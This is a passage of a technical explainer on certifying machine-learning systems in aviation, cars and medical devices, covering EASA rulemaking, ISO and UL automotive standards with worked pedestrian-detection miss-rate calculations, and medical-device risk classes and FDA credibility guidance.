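EASA can require a particular project to follow its concept papers, although they are not binding law. It did this in *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a "special condition" issued after it received proposals to build neural networks into aircraft systems. The existing rules for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. The condition requires applicants to show that they comply with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper.

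General rules are coming in two stages. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It translates the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation terms and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told the training publisher Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not permit learning during operation. Developers would have to train an improved version offline and introduce it through a controlled change.

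The second proposal will connect these general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step.

Proposed Issue 03, the draft third issue of the concept paper, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. The terms of reference base the rulemaking on Issue 02, so the draft's additions will not automatically become part of the rules.

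The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules than EASA has proposed. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and it warned against rules that give AI even limited operational authority. Applied literally, its objection to black boxes could rule out even a deep network that only outlines runways on a display. EASA instead expects explanations to suit the people who need them. A pilot needs to know that the outline is unreliable in the current fog, whereas an accident investigator may need the recorded images and a detailed technical analysis.

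### Large language models

EASA included large language models in its longer-term plans in 2024, but it did not write Issue 02 to cover them. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 03 would cover them and allow developers to use ready-made models if they evaluated performance carefully and stayed within strict limits on criticality.

Purchased language models fit the existing objectives poorly. The aviation company did not choose the training data and often cannot inspect it, so it cannot match the data to an operational design domain or be sure that the training set excluded its test questions.

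Unused functions pose another difficulty. Under Issue 02, a developer who reuses a commercial model must analyse the functions that the new system does not need and prepare to deactivate them. In a conventional program, this might mean disabling a menu or a section of code. But a language model that a maintenance company uses to summarise defect reports can also recommend repairs, and engineers have no separate section of code to switch off for that function. They can restrict the model's inputs and what other software does with its outputs, but an unwanted recommendation could still appear in a summary. A low limit on criticality makes sense until developers have a better way to handle unused functions.

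### Credit for a net safety benefit

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that, under Proposed Issue 03, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, could not take a system below a set minimum, and would need approval from a special EASA board. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities does not mention this rule. It says that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

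The case for the rule is that certification has traditionally been based on the harm a system could do when it fails, without accounting for the harm it prevents when it works. Suppose crews have ten serious landing accidents in ten million approaches. A runway detector developed to DAL C would prevent four and cause one, leaving seven if every aircraft had it. But DAL C development makes the detector so expensive that only half the fleet installs it, so the total is 8.5. If DAL D were enough, every aircraft would have the detector. Even if the less thorough development doubled the accidents it causes from one to two, the total would be eight, so the lower level would save lives.

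If the detector at DAL D caused three accidents instead of two, the total would be nine, and the stricter rule would be safer. Which rule is safer depends on how much reliability is lost between one level and the next, which nobody has measured even for conventional software. EASA's board would have to rely on an estimate of this loss in every case.

The rule could also weaken the evidence it depends on. To show a net benefit, the developer needs to know how often the detector will be wrong in service. Moving from DAL C to DAL D appears to make generalisation bounds and input monitoring optional, though both help to estimate that error rate. The draft partly addresses this with "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without influencing them. Developers could compare its outputs with the aircraft's true position and estimate its error rate before asking for a reduction.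 Shadow operations would show much less about how crews behave once they rely on the display.

If EASA kept the restrictions of Issue 02 and applied them after the reduction, a detector that steers the aircraft could drop from DAL B to DAL C and become eligible for approval, even though a wrong runway position would cause the same harm as before. EASA could prevent this by applying the restrictions to the level that the hazard originally required.

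The rule is easiest to defend when crews can ignore the aid, they previously had nothing comparable, and shadow operations have produced a credible estimate of its error rate. A detector that warns pilots when they have lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway might qualify. The rule is much harder to defend for a system that replaces equipment that already works well, because the benefit is small and the new errors add to the risk.

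## Cars: when nothing has broken but the AI is not good enough

A car maker can't use an ASIL to look up which learning objectives apply, as an aircraft developer can with a DAL, because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A pedestrian detector that misses someone in fog may be working exactly as built, but with a network that isn't good enough for fog. Engineers call this a *performance insufficiency*.

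### What an ASIL leaves out

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW assured its first SAE Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper points to two limits of ISO 26262. The standard takes a safe specification as given, so if the specification doesn't say that the car must slow for potholes, engineers who follow the standard will not look for failures to slow. It also calls for developers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system. If the requirement is to locate any pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre, enough testing will always turn up a violation.

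An attentive driver makes the gap manageable. If a lane-keeping system steers violently, the driver can't correct it, so the hazard is rated ASIL D. But a simple limit on steering force removes that hazard without any perception model. The remaining hazard is a gentle drift out of the lane, which most drivers can correct and which usually gets no ASIL. The developers can then set a tolerable rate for the drift, such as once in 1,000 hours, and demonstrate it on the road. Werling and colleagues find that at Level 3, where the driver is no longer watching, the perception system has to meet both kinds of requirement, the ASIL and the tolerable rate.

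Even with a driver, a component without an ASIL can be dangerous. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give an example from their work at the chipmaker Qualcomm in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A car is on a road that runs beside a motorway and looks like one. The perception system wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers hands-off steering, which the driver accepts. The hazard analysis rated this S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, too low for an ASIL. Under the companion standard, ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings call for an assessment of the residual risk, however rare the situation is.

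The next edition of ISO 26262 will not close this gap. The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* that ISO put to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026 still excludes from its scope the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post by the safety testing company UL, predicted updates for AI and a release in 2027. The 2018 edition remains current until ISO publishes the third edition.

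### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These may lie in the specification, as with the potholes, or in the performance of a component, as with the fog. The standard also covers misuse that developers could foresee, such as a driver reading while the car steers, but not cyberattacks. It dates from 2022, and ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition in July 2026.

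A *triggering condition* is something in the driving scenario that causes an insufficiency to produce hazardous behaviour. The network's weakness in fog is present from the end of training, but it does no harm until the car encounters a pedestrian in fog. Much of the work under ISO 21448 is finding such conditions. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are already known and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

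| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian uses a zebra crossing in daylight, and the car stops | A pedestrian crosses in thick fog, and tests have shown that the detector often misses them |
| **Unknown** | Someone crosses while carrying a mirror, which nobody has tested but the detector could handle | Someone crosses on a skateboard, and nobody has noticed that the detector ignores them |

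*PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, describes an example from the standard. A detection algorithm ignores a skateboarder because they are moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

Developers reduce the known hazardous area by changing the design, for example by adding foggy images to the training set, fitting a radar, or disabling self-driving in fog. They then test the scenario again, and if the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario moves to the known, non-hazardous area. They reduce the unknown hazardous area by looking for new hazardous scenarios in long test drives, simulations with unusual combinations of conditions, and reports from cars already in use. If a test car fails to brake for a skateboarder on a closed track, that scenario becomes known and developers can start fixing the failure.

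Engineers can estimate how often unknown scenarios will occur, even though they cannot count them. One method is the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a test fleet records 200,000 encounters with pedestrians in ordinary traffic, and engineers find four kinds of hazardous miss that have each happened exactly once. Engineers would then estimate that 4 in 200,000 future encounters, or one in 50,000, will involve a kind of hazardous miss not yet seen. The estimate is only good if the test routes resemble the roads where customers will drive and the engineers notice every miss.

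### From vehicle requirements to data requirements

ISO 21448 works mainly at the vehicle level, but the developers of the network need requirements they can train and test against. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives guidance on deriving those requirements. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts both older standards to AI components. It leaves the hazard analysis to them and has no integrity scale of its own. The division of work looks roughly like this:

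| What goes wrong | Where developers find guidance |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes one of the network's stored numbers | ISO 26262, as adapted by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The working network misses a pedestrian in fog | ISO 21448 for the vehicle, ISO/PAS 8800 for the model and its data |
| Nobody specified how the car should respond to potholes | ISO 21448 |
| A working network overestimates the charge left in a battery | ISO/PAS 8800 |

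ISO 21448 covers functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, so it does not apply to a battery estimator. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of one such estimator, treats ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 as sufficient for a system without complex sensors.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how a derivation might go for the hands-off steering function. They start from a requirement on the vehicle, that it must use diverse sensing to confirm it is inside its operational design domain. From there they work through several sources of more specific requirements:

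- *Desired properties of the model.* For robustness, its accuracy may fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by five metres. For reliability, it must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- *The safety analysis.* The worst error is failing to notice that the car is about to leave its domain. The module must therefore compute a confidence score at least five times a second and, if the score falls below 0.80, request a driver alert and a controlled slowdown within 100 milliseconds.
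- *Known insufficiencies.* Sensors drift out of alignment, so the module must check its camera and satellite positioning every ten minutes.

The paper presents this as a proof of concept, and its figures show how easily such requirements can conflict. If the module classifies the road as often as it computes the confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, but the same requirement allows only one. A percentage is therefore of little use until the developers state whether it applies per image, per encounter or per hour of driving.

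ISO/PAS 8800 also sets out a life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design through verification to maintenance. Developers have to link each safety requirement for the AI to requirements for the data, so that they can trace from either one to the other. For example, if a pedestrian detector must work in light fog, the data team needs targets for the number, variety and labelling quality of foggy images. If the team later discovers that all of those images come from one town, it can use the link to find which safety requirement the data no longer adequately supports.

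Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests this conversion for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it. They also criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for recommending the same methods whatever the integrity level, so the list of learning tasks is no stricter at ASIL D than at ASIL A. EASA's tables, by contrast, select objectives by level. ISO is now preparing a series of standards, ISO 8800, which could add this kind of grading. It registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on 7 October 2026, but that part covers only definitions and concepts.

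### Choosing the acceptable risk

All three standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances. This definition doesn't include a number, so engineers need a further principle to set one. Abbaspour and colleagues list four that developers use with ISO 21448. A new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces (a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB), it should produce a positive risk balance, its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and it should not add noticeably to the risk of death that people face from natural causes.

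A *positive risk balance* means that people come to less harm with the automated system than without it. BMW's framework applies the test separately to injuries of any severity, to severe or fatal injuries, and to deaths:

k × (system's injury rate) < (human drivers' injury rate)

The factor k is greater than 1 and provides a safety margin. In an invented example from Werling and colleagues, a billion hours of manual driving produce 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10^-7 per hour. With k = 2, the system's rate would have to stay below 7.5 × 10^-8 per hour. Because the developers must pass the test at each level of injury, they can't offset extra deaths with a large reduction in bruises.

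The result depends heavily on which human drivers the system is compared with. If a third of the deaths in the statistics involve drunk drivers, a system could beat the average and still be no safer than a sober driver. Both must also be compared on similar roads. Werling and colleagues note that narrowing a system's operational design domain can make the target stricter, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the conditions that remain.

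#### Who bears the remaining risk

Critics object that automated cars can reduce total deaths while putting some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, 60 in cars and 40 on foot, and automated cars would kill 30 in cars and 50 on foot. The total falls from 100 to 80, so the risk balance is positive, but pedestrians are now 25% more likely to die, although they neither chose the system nor benefit from riding in it. The risk could also rise for children or wheelchair users if the training data contained few of them.

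People who defend using the average reply that rejecting the system would mean 20 more deaths a year, and that many accepted safety measures also shift some risk from one person to another. They can add that developers can apply the test to each group separately. This works for pedestrians as a whole, because enough of them are killed to allow a useful comparison, but accidents involving wheelchair users are too rare. Developers can still test the detector on as many images of wheelchair users as they choose to collect.

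A small difference in accuracy can hide a large difference in miss rates. Abbaspour and colleagues limit the difference in their module's accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas to two percentage points. A pedestrian detector that found 99% of adults and 97% of children would also differ by two points, but it would miss children three times as often. A limit on the ratio of miss rates would reveal this. The objection is a good reason not to treat a positive balance as sufficient for approval, but a weaker reason to reject a system that improves the average if the developers can find the group that does worse and fix the cause before release.

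### How often the detector may miss a pedestrian

Developers can derive a target for the detector from the target for the whole vehicle. In an example with invented figures, human drivers in a city seriously injure or kill a pedestrian once in five million hours, a rate of 2 × 10^-7 per hour. The developers of a driverless car want it to be at least twice as safe on the same streets, so they set a limit of 10^-7 per hour. They allot a fifth of this, 2 × 10^-8 per hour, to injuries and deaths that occur because the car fails to detect a pedestrian, and the rest to other causes such as late braking and hardware faults.

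BMW's framework relates such a target to the system's behaviour by multiplying four factors:

injury rate = encounters per hour × P(miss) × P(collision, if missed) × P(serious injury, if hit)

Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours. Half of the pedestrians it misses get out of the way, and 40% of those it hits are seriously injured or killed. Then:

P(miss) = 2 × 10^-8 / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 10^-6

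The car is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in a million encounters. The hazard is rated ASIL D because nobody in the car can brake, but the developers could not have derived this limit from the rating. Werling and colleagues derive a stricter limit, 5 × 10^-7, for a car that must avoid a vehicle partly blocking its lane, even though that hazard is rated only ASIL B.

No camera network comes close to one miss in a million images. But the car sees each pedestrian in several images, and a *tracker* combines them. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 16 metres to stop, including a short delay before the brakes act. If a pedestrian steps out 23 metres ahead, the car has 7 metres, or half a second, in which to detect them. A camera that takes ten frames a second provides five chances. If one detection is enough to start braking, the car misses the pedestrian only when the network misses them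 in all five frames. If the misses are independent, the permitted miss rate per frame, m, is:

m^5 = 10^-6, so m ≈ 0.063

A network that misses one pedestrian in sixteen (about 6%) would appear to be good enough. If the tracker waits for two detections to avoid braking for shadows, the permitted miss rate falls to about 2.1%. Real projects set similar requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator, allows a miss rate of 7% within 50 metres.

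#### Why the multiplication fails

Misses in neighbouring frames are not independent, because the frames are almost identical. If the network misses a dark coat against a dark wall in one frame, it will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. If the misses were treated as independent, a camera with 30 frames a second would give the network 15 chances in the same half-second, and the calculated probability of missing the pedestrian would drop from 10^-6 to 10^-18, even though the extra frames contain hardly any new information.

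Fog makes the error easy to calculate. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in thick fog, where the network misses pedestrians in 80% of frames. In all other conditions it misses them in 6.2% of frames, so the average is still 6.3%. Even if misses are independent within each kind of weather, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all five frames becomes:

0.001 × 0.8^5 + 0.999 × 0.062^5 ≈ 0.00033

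That is one encounter in 3,000, about 330 times the limit, even though the network's average miss rate is the same as before. Almost all of the risk comes from fog, so perfect detection in clear weather would barely change the result. The developers would have to cut the miss rate in fog to about 25%, and even that leaves no allowance for misses in other weather. Or they could keep the car from driving in fog, so that no more than about one encounter in 330,000 happens in those conditions.

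The developers therefore need requirements for whole sequences and for each triggering condition, as well as an average. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* requires that the network miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences. If the network missed 7% of the time, independently in each frame, only about 96% of sequences would meet that limit, so the sequence requirement is stricter than a 7% average miss rate. It still allows one sequence in a hundred to fail, which is far too many for a driverless car.

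Trackers can also keep tracking an object when the detector briefly misses it, so the main danger is a long run of misses. In the scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen independent misses in a row would be extremely unlikely, but at ten frames a second, glare lasting a second and a half could cause them all.

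For a lidar detector, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) recommends counting each recorded sequence as one observation, however many frames it contains, unless the developers can show that the frames are independent. The paper also examines whether to set a separate threshold for accepting detections in each condition. This is simple for distance, which the car can work out from the detection itself, but for rain the car needs a separate rain signal, and the developers have to include that signal's errors in the calculation. Such a threshold limits only the false detections that the car accepts, so the developers need a second target for the objects it misses.

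Adding different sensors helps more than adding frames, but the calculation still assumes that failures are independent. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 × 10^-5. But if heavy spray from a lorry blinds two of the sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, that adds 10^-4, making the total about ten times the original estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably include no such spray, so it would not reveal the problem. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and they train the three channels on separate data to make simultaneous failures less likely.

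### An assurance case instead of a level

UL 4600, an American standard that UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles without a human driver. It requires the developer to present an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. It does not prescribe an integrity level. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that UL 4600 names specific problems with neural networks, including inputs that an attacker has altered to deceive them, and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously.

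This suits a trained model because the argument does not assume that anyone can inspect the network. The developers of the city car could show how a lower speed near parked vehicles, a second type of sensor, and a ban on driving in fog together bring the miss rate down to one in a million. They would also have to defend the figures behind that target, such as one braking encounter every ten hours. They would have no reason to state such figures if they were working only to an ASIL.

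Assurance cases lack the common yardstick that ASILs provide. A car maker can order a brake controller to ASIL D and expect any competent supplier to know what that involves. An assurance case for one vehicle gives a supplier little guidance on how to build a part for another. Two developers might also choose targets that differ by a factor of ten, and an assessor would have to decide whether each had justified its choice. Braband and Schäbe observed that the 2019 draft set out what to argue but not how. They quote its warning: "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle."

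A developer can use the standards together, keeping ASILs for the brake controller and the code that runs the network, and following ISO/PAS 8800 for the model and its data. In the assurance case, the developer then has to justify the miss rate, which no ASIL covers, and show that the separate pieces of evidence, taken together, establish that the vehicle is safe.

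## Medical devices: risk classes, model influence and credibility

Makers of medical devices can justify a device's risks by its benefit to patients. A radiotherapy machine damages healthy tissue, but hospitals use it because an untreated tumour is usually worse. Regulators apply the same reasoning to software, so a trained model that makes many mistakes can be acceptable if it helps enough people and something else catches its worst errors.

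One example is a tool that alerts specialists to possible strokes. When a patient arrives with a suspected stroke, staff take a CT scan of the blood vessels in the head. A trained model checks the scan for a blocked large artery and, if it detects one, sends an alert to the stroke specialist's phone. A radiologist still reads every scan in the usual queue. The tool and its figures are invented, but it resembles Viz.ai's ContaCT, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in February 2018.

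### Weighing risk against benefit

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, is the standard that manufacturers use to manage such risks. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels. Van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, describes the process as a cycle of six steps:

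1. *Plan.* The manufacturer writes down the criteria for acceptable risk at the start, so that nobody can adjust them later to fit the results.
2. *Assess.* The team describes the intended use and the misuse it can foresee, looks for situations that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
3. *Control.* The team reduces the risks that do not meet the criteria.
4. *Evaluate the overall residual risk.* Many small risks can add up to a large one, so the team weighs all of them together against the benefits of the device.
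5. *Review.* Before sale, the manufacturer checks that the team has carried out the plan.
6. *Monitor.* The manufacturer actively collects information from production and use, and reopens the earlier steps if something has changed.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 scans show a blocked artery, and that the model finds 90 of them and misses 10. A miss does no harm if the radiologist reaches the scan as soon as before. But radiologists who can see the alerts may start to read flagged scans first, and then a patient whose blockage the model missed waits longer than they would have without the tool. The probability of harm is the product of two others:

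P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability of the hazardous situation, in which a scan showing a blocked artery waits longer because there was no alert. Here, P1 is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. If the extra wait leaves one in ten of these patients with a worse disability, P2 is 0.1 and the tool harms one patient per 1,000 scans.

ISO 14971 ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The best is a design in which the hazardous situation cannot arise. For example, the alert could go only to the specialist, so that radiologists have no reason to reorder their queue. Next come protective measures, such as an alarm when any suspected stroke has waited 15 minutes. Warnings and training come last, because they depend on radiologists remembering, even when tired, that a scan without an alert may still show a stroke.

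If a risk still fails the criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, a benefit–risk analysis can justify it. The overall evaluation in step 4 weighs benefits for every device. Suppose the alert brings in the specialist 50 minutes sooner for the 90 patients whose blockage the model finds, and this spares nine of them a lasting disability. In a small-town hospital, that benefit could outweigh the harm to one patient. At a large city hospital where a specialist already looks at every scan within ten minutes, the alert would prevent almost no disabilities, but the harm to one patient may remain. The model could therefore be worth using in the first hospital but not the second, even with the same error rate.

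As with automated cars, the overall result can be good while some people face more risk, for example if the model misses more blockages in older patients. Two manufacturers could disagree about whether this is acceptable and both comply with ISO 14971, because each writes its own criteria for acceptable risk within the limits of the law and of what comparable products achieve.

#### Guidance for machine learning

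The American standards body AAMI wrote a guide, TIR34971, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO (2026) built on it in June with its own specification, ISO/TS 24971-2, which keeps the six steps of ISO 14971 and adds no requirements. For devices that contain a trained model, it explains what to look for at each step, including biased data, overfitting and opaque results.

The ISO final draft recommends two things that a software team would not do by habit. Before developing the model, the manufacturer should decide how well it has to perform, since test results could otherwise influence the target. The risk team should also include people who know what the data mean in clinical practice and how the device fits into the clinic's work. A data scientist can measure that the stroke model finds 90% of blockages, but would need somebody from the ward to point out that no radiologist is in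 the building at night, when a miss would do the most damage.

IEC 63450, a separate standard on testing devices that use AI, is still a draft. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) was open for public comment in Germany until 24 September.

### Software safety classes A to C

ISO 14971 produces a judgement about a whole device, without a letter or number. IEC 62304, which covers how manufacturers develop and maintain the software, defines letter classes for that software. Under the amended rules in IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), software is Class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if measures outside the software keep the resulting risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even with those measures, the software is Class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury and Class C when it is death or serious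 injury.

| Work required | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements, tests of the whole system, a list of known faults at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documented architecture, checks on each software unit, integration tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design of each unit, proof that parts kept separate for safety really are separate | No | No | Yes |

Kaestner, who helped to write the standard, says in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* that manufacturers often get the classification wrong. They should assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 100%, and consider what happens next. Safety checks inside the software do not lower the class, since they are software too. Benefits do not lower it either, so the nine patients whom the stroke tool helps do not affect the class, although they count under ISO 14971. Only measures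 outside the software can lower it, such as hardware, an independent program or a hospital procedure.

The stroke tool is Class C because a failure means a missed blockage, which can cause death or permanent disability. But if the hospital guarantees that a radiologist reads every scan in time, and this makes the risk acceptable, the tool becomes Class A. It cannot be Class B, because the harm is serious whenever it occurs. The manufacturer can therefore move from the strictest class to the least strict by relying on a procedure carried out by people it does not employ. The experiments on automation bias are a reason for caution, because a radiologist who first sees "no blockage found" is a weaker check than one who reads the scan alone. A redesign of the display could therefore invalidate the argument for Class A even if the model is unchanged.

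The assumption that software always fails suits a trained model rather well, but the extra work in Class C is less suitable. As with DO-178C in aviation, a manufacturer could do all of that work on the surrounding code without learning how many blockages the model misses.

#### The second edition

The committee is replacing the three classes with two levels of process rigour. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I essentially replaces Class A, and Level II replaces B and C. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported in July 2026 that the first committee draft had drawn nearly 1,500 comments, that a second draft would follow, and that publication might not come until 2029. Some members of the German committee want guidance on how much rigour to apply within Level II, which could in effect restore the distinction between B and C.

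IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports two further proposals. An annex on AI would offer guidance without new obligations, and Level I would be limited to software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation. If the committee keeps the second rule, the stroke tool will be at Level II however good the radiologist's check is. The manufacturer would have less incentive to add safeguards outside the software, but it could no longer use a busy doctor's check to justify a lower class.

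### The regulators' matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules, proposed a third way of grading in 2014. It applies to software that is itself a medical device, and it combines the patient's condition with the role of the software's output. The FDA gives the matrix as follows, with category IV having the highest impact.

| Role of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
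|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

A stroke is a critical condition, and the forum counts triage as driving clinical management because the output guides the next step in care without settling the diagnosis. The stroke tool is therefore in Category III. If the manufacturer instead sold the same model to decide which patients should receive clot-dissolving drugs, the output would determine treatment and the tool would be in Category IV. The rows work like a short authority scale, so the matrix combines authority and severity, much as the US military's table does.

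The matrix does not include the model's error rate or how much other information the doctor has. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements it with a long list of features to describe, including who uses the software, where its output enters the clinical work and how it will change over time. The document treats identical products with different contexts of use as different devices. It also covers software inside hardware, and leaves classification to each country's law.

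The stroke tool comes out like this:

| Scheme | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Acceptable if the residual risk meets the manufacturer's criteria and the benefits outweigh it | A hospital where patients already see a specialist quickly |
| IEC 62304 | Class C, or A if the radiologist's reading makes the risk acceptable | Removing or weakening that reading |
| IMDRF matrix | Category III | Using the output to choose the treatment |

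These results are consistent with each other. A Category III tool can be in Class A, which would mean that its output matters a great deal but the hospital is well protected when the output is wrong. The manufacturer cannot determine from any of the three results how many scans to test the model on, or which hospitals the scans should come from.

### Model influence and decision consequence

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a way to connect the evidence for an AI model to the model's risk, though for medicines, not devices. Drug companies increasingly use AI to produce data that the agency relies on to judge whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* describes how to establish that such a model is *credible*, meaning that its output deserves trust for a particular purpose. The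 draft does not cover drug discovery, as IntuitionLabs notes, or office uses that affect neither patients nor the reliability of a study.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises the framework as seven steps. The company first states the question it wants to answer. It then defines the *context of use*, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the question. Third, it assesses the *model risk*, which has two parts. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how bad the result would be if the decision were wrong. The company then plans the evidence in proportion to that risk, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

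The vocabulary comes from V&V 40, a standard for computer simulations of medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. An engineer might simulate whether a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, will crack after ten years of heartbeats. A mistake wastes some time if the simulation only helps to choose which stents to test in the laboratory, but it can harm patients if the simulation replaces the laboratory test, so the engineer then has to prove much more about the simulation. V&V 40 divides that proof into verification (the program solves its equations correctly), validation (the results match experiments) and applicability (the experiments resemble the intended use).

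A trained model does not solve physics equations, so verification can do less for it, and its credibility depends more on the data and the tests. The FDA recognised this difference in 2023, when it adopted the V&V 40 approach for devices but limited that guidance to models based on physics or another known mechanism. Its draft guidance for drugs applies the risk part of the approach to AI. The draft asks companies to describe the model, the training data and the test results, and to show that the test data are independent of the training data and suit the context of use.

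#### Sending trial participants home

One example in the FDA's draft concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, doctors kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after the dose. The company wants a model to predict who is at low risk, so that those people can go home. The following figures are invented. Of 1,000 participants, 50 will have the reaction. The model labels 700 as low risk, including seven of the 50.

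If the model alone decides, its influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because seven people will have a life-threatening reaction at home. The model risk is therefore high, and the company needs the strongest evidence it can get, such as tests on participants from other trials and hospitals, with results for each age group.

Now suppose everyone also has a blood test six hours after the dose, and goes home only if both the model and the test show low risk. The consequences of a wrong decision are as serious as before, but no one goes home on the model's prediction alone. If the test catches six of the seven, one person has the reaction at home. The model risk is lower, and the company needs less evidence to justify using the model, provided the test is independent of it. If the model bases its prediction on the same substance in the blood, the test may well miss the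 same seven people.

Under the draft, a company whose model turns out not to be good enough can lower the model's influence by adding other evidence to the decision. It can also strengthen the case for the model, put controls around it, change it, or give up this use of it. An aircraft developer has nearly the same choices when the achieved level falls short of the required one.

The framework is more flexible than a scale of letters, but also vaguer. It has no table for converting model risk into a number of patients or an acceptable error rate, so companies have to settle this with the FDA, preferably early. Influence is also hard to measure. If doctors approve the model's recommendations without reading them, the model has more influence than the company assumed, and the company has planned its evidence for too low a risk. A company could check this during a trial by recording how often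 doctors reject the model's recommendations when they are wrong.

The FDA has not yet finalised the guidance, as far as its public record shows. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, described it as a draft in February, and the agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still had the January 2025 version in June. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten general principles for AI in drug development in January 2026.

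### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial, run in Sweden's breast screening programme, is the best test so far of adjusting the amount of human checking to an AI's output. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which an AI system first gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so no woman got a result from the AI alone. The radiologists could see the score and, on the more suspicious images, marks where the system had found something.

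Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after following the women for two years. The figures on detection and workload had appeared earlier.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
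| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

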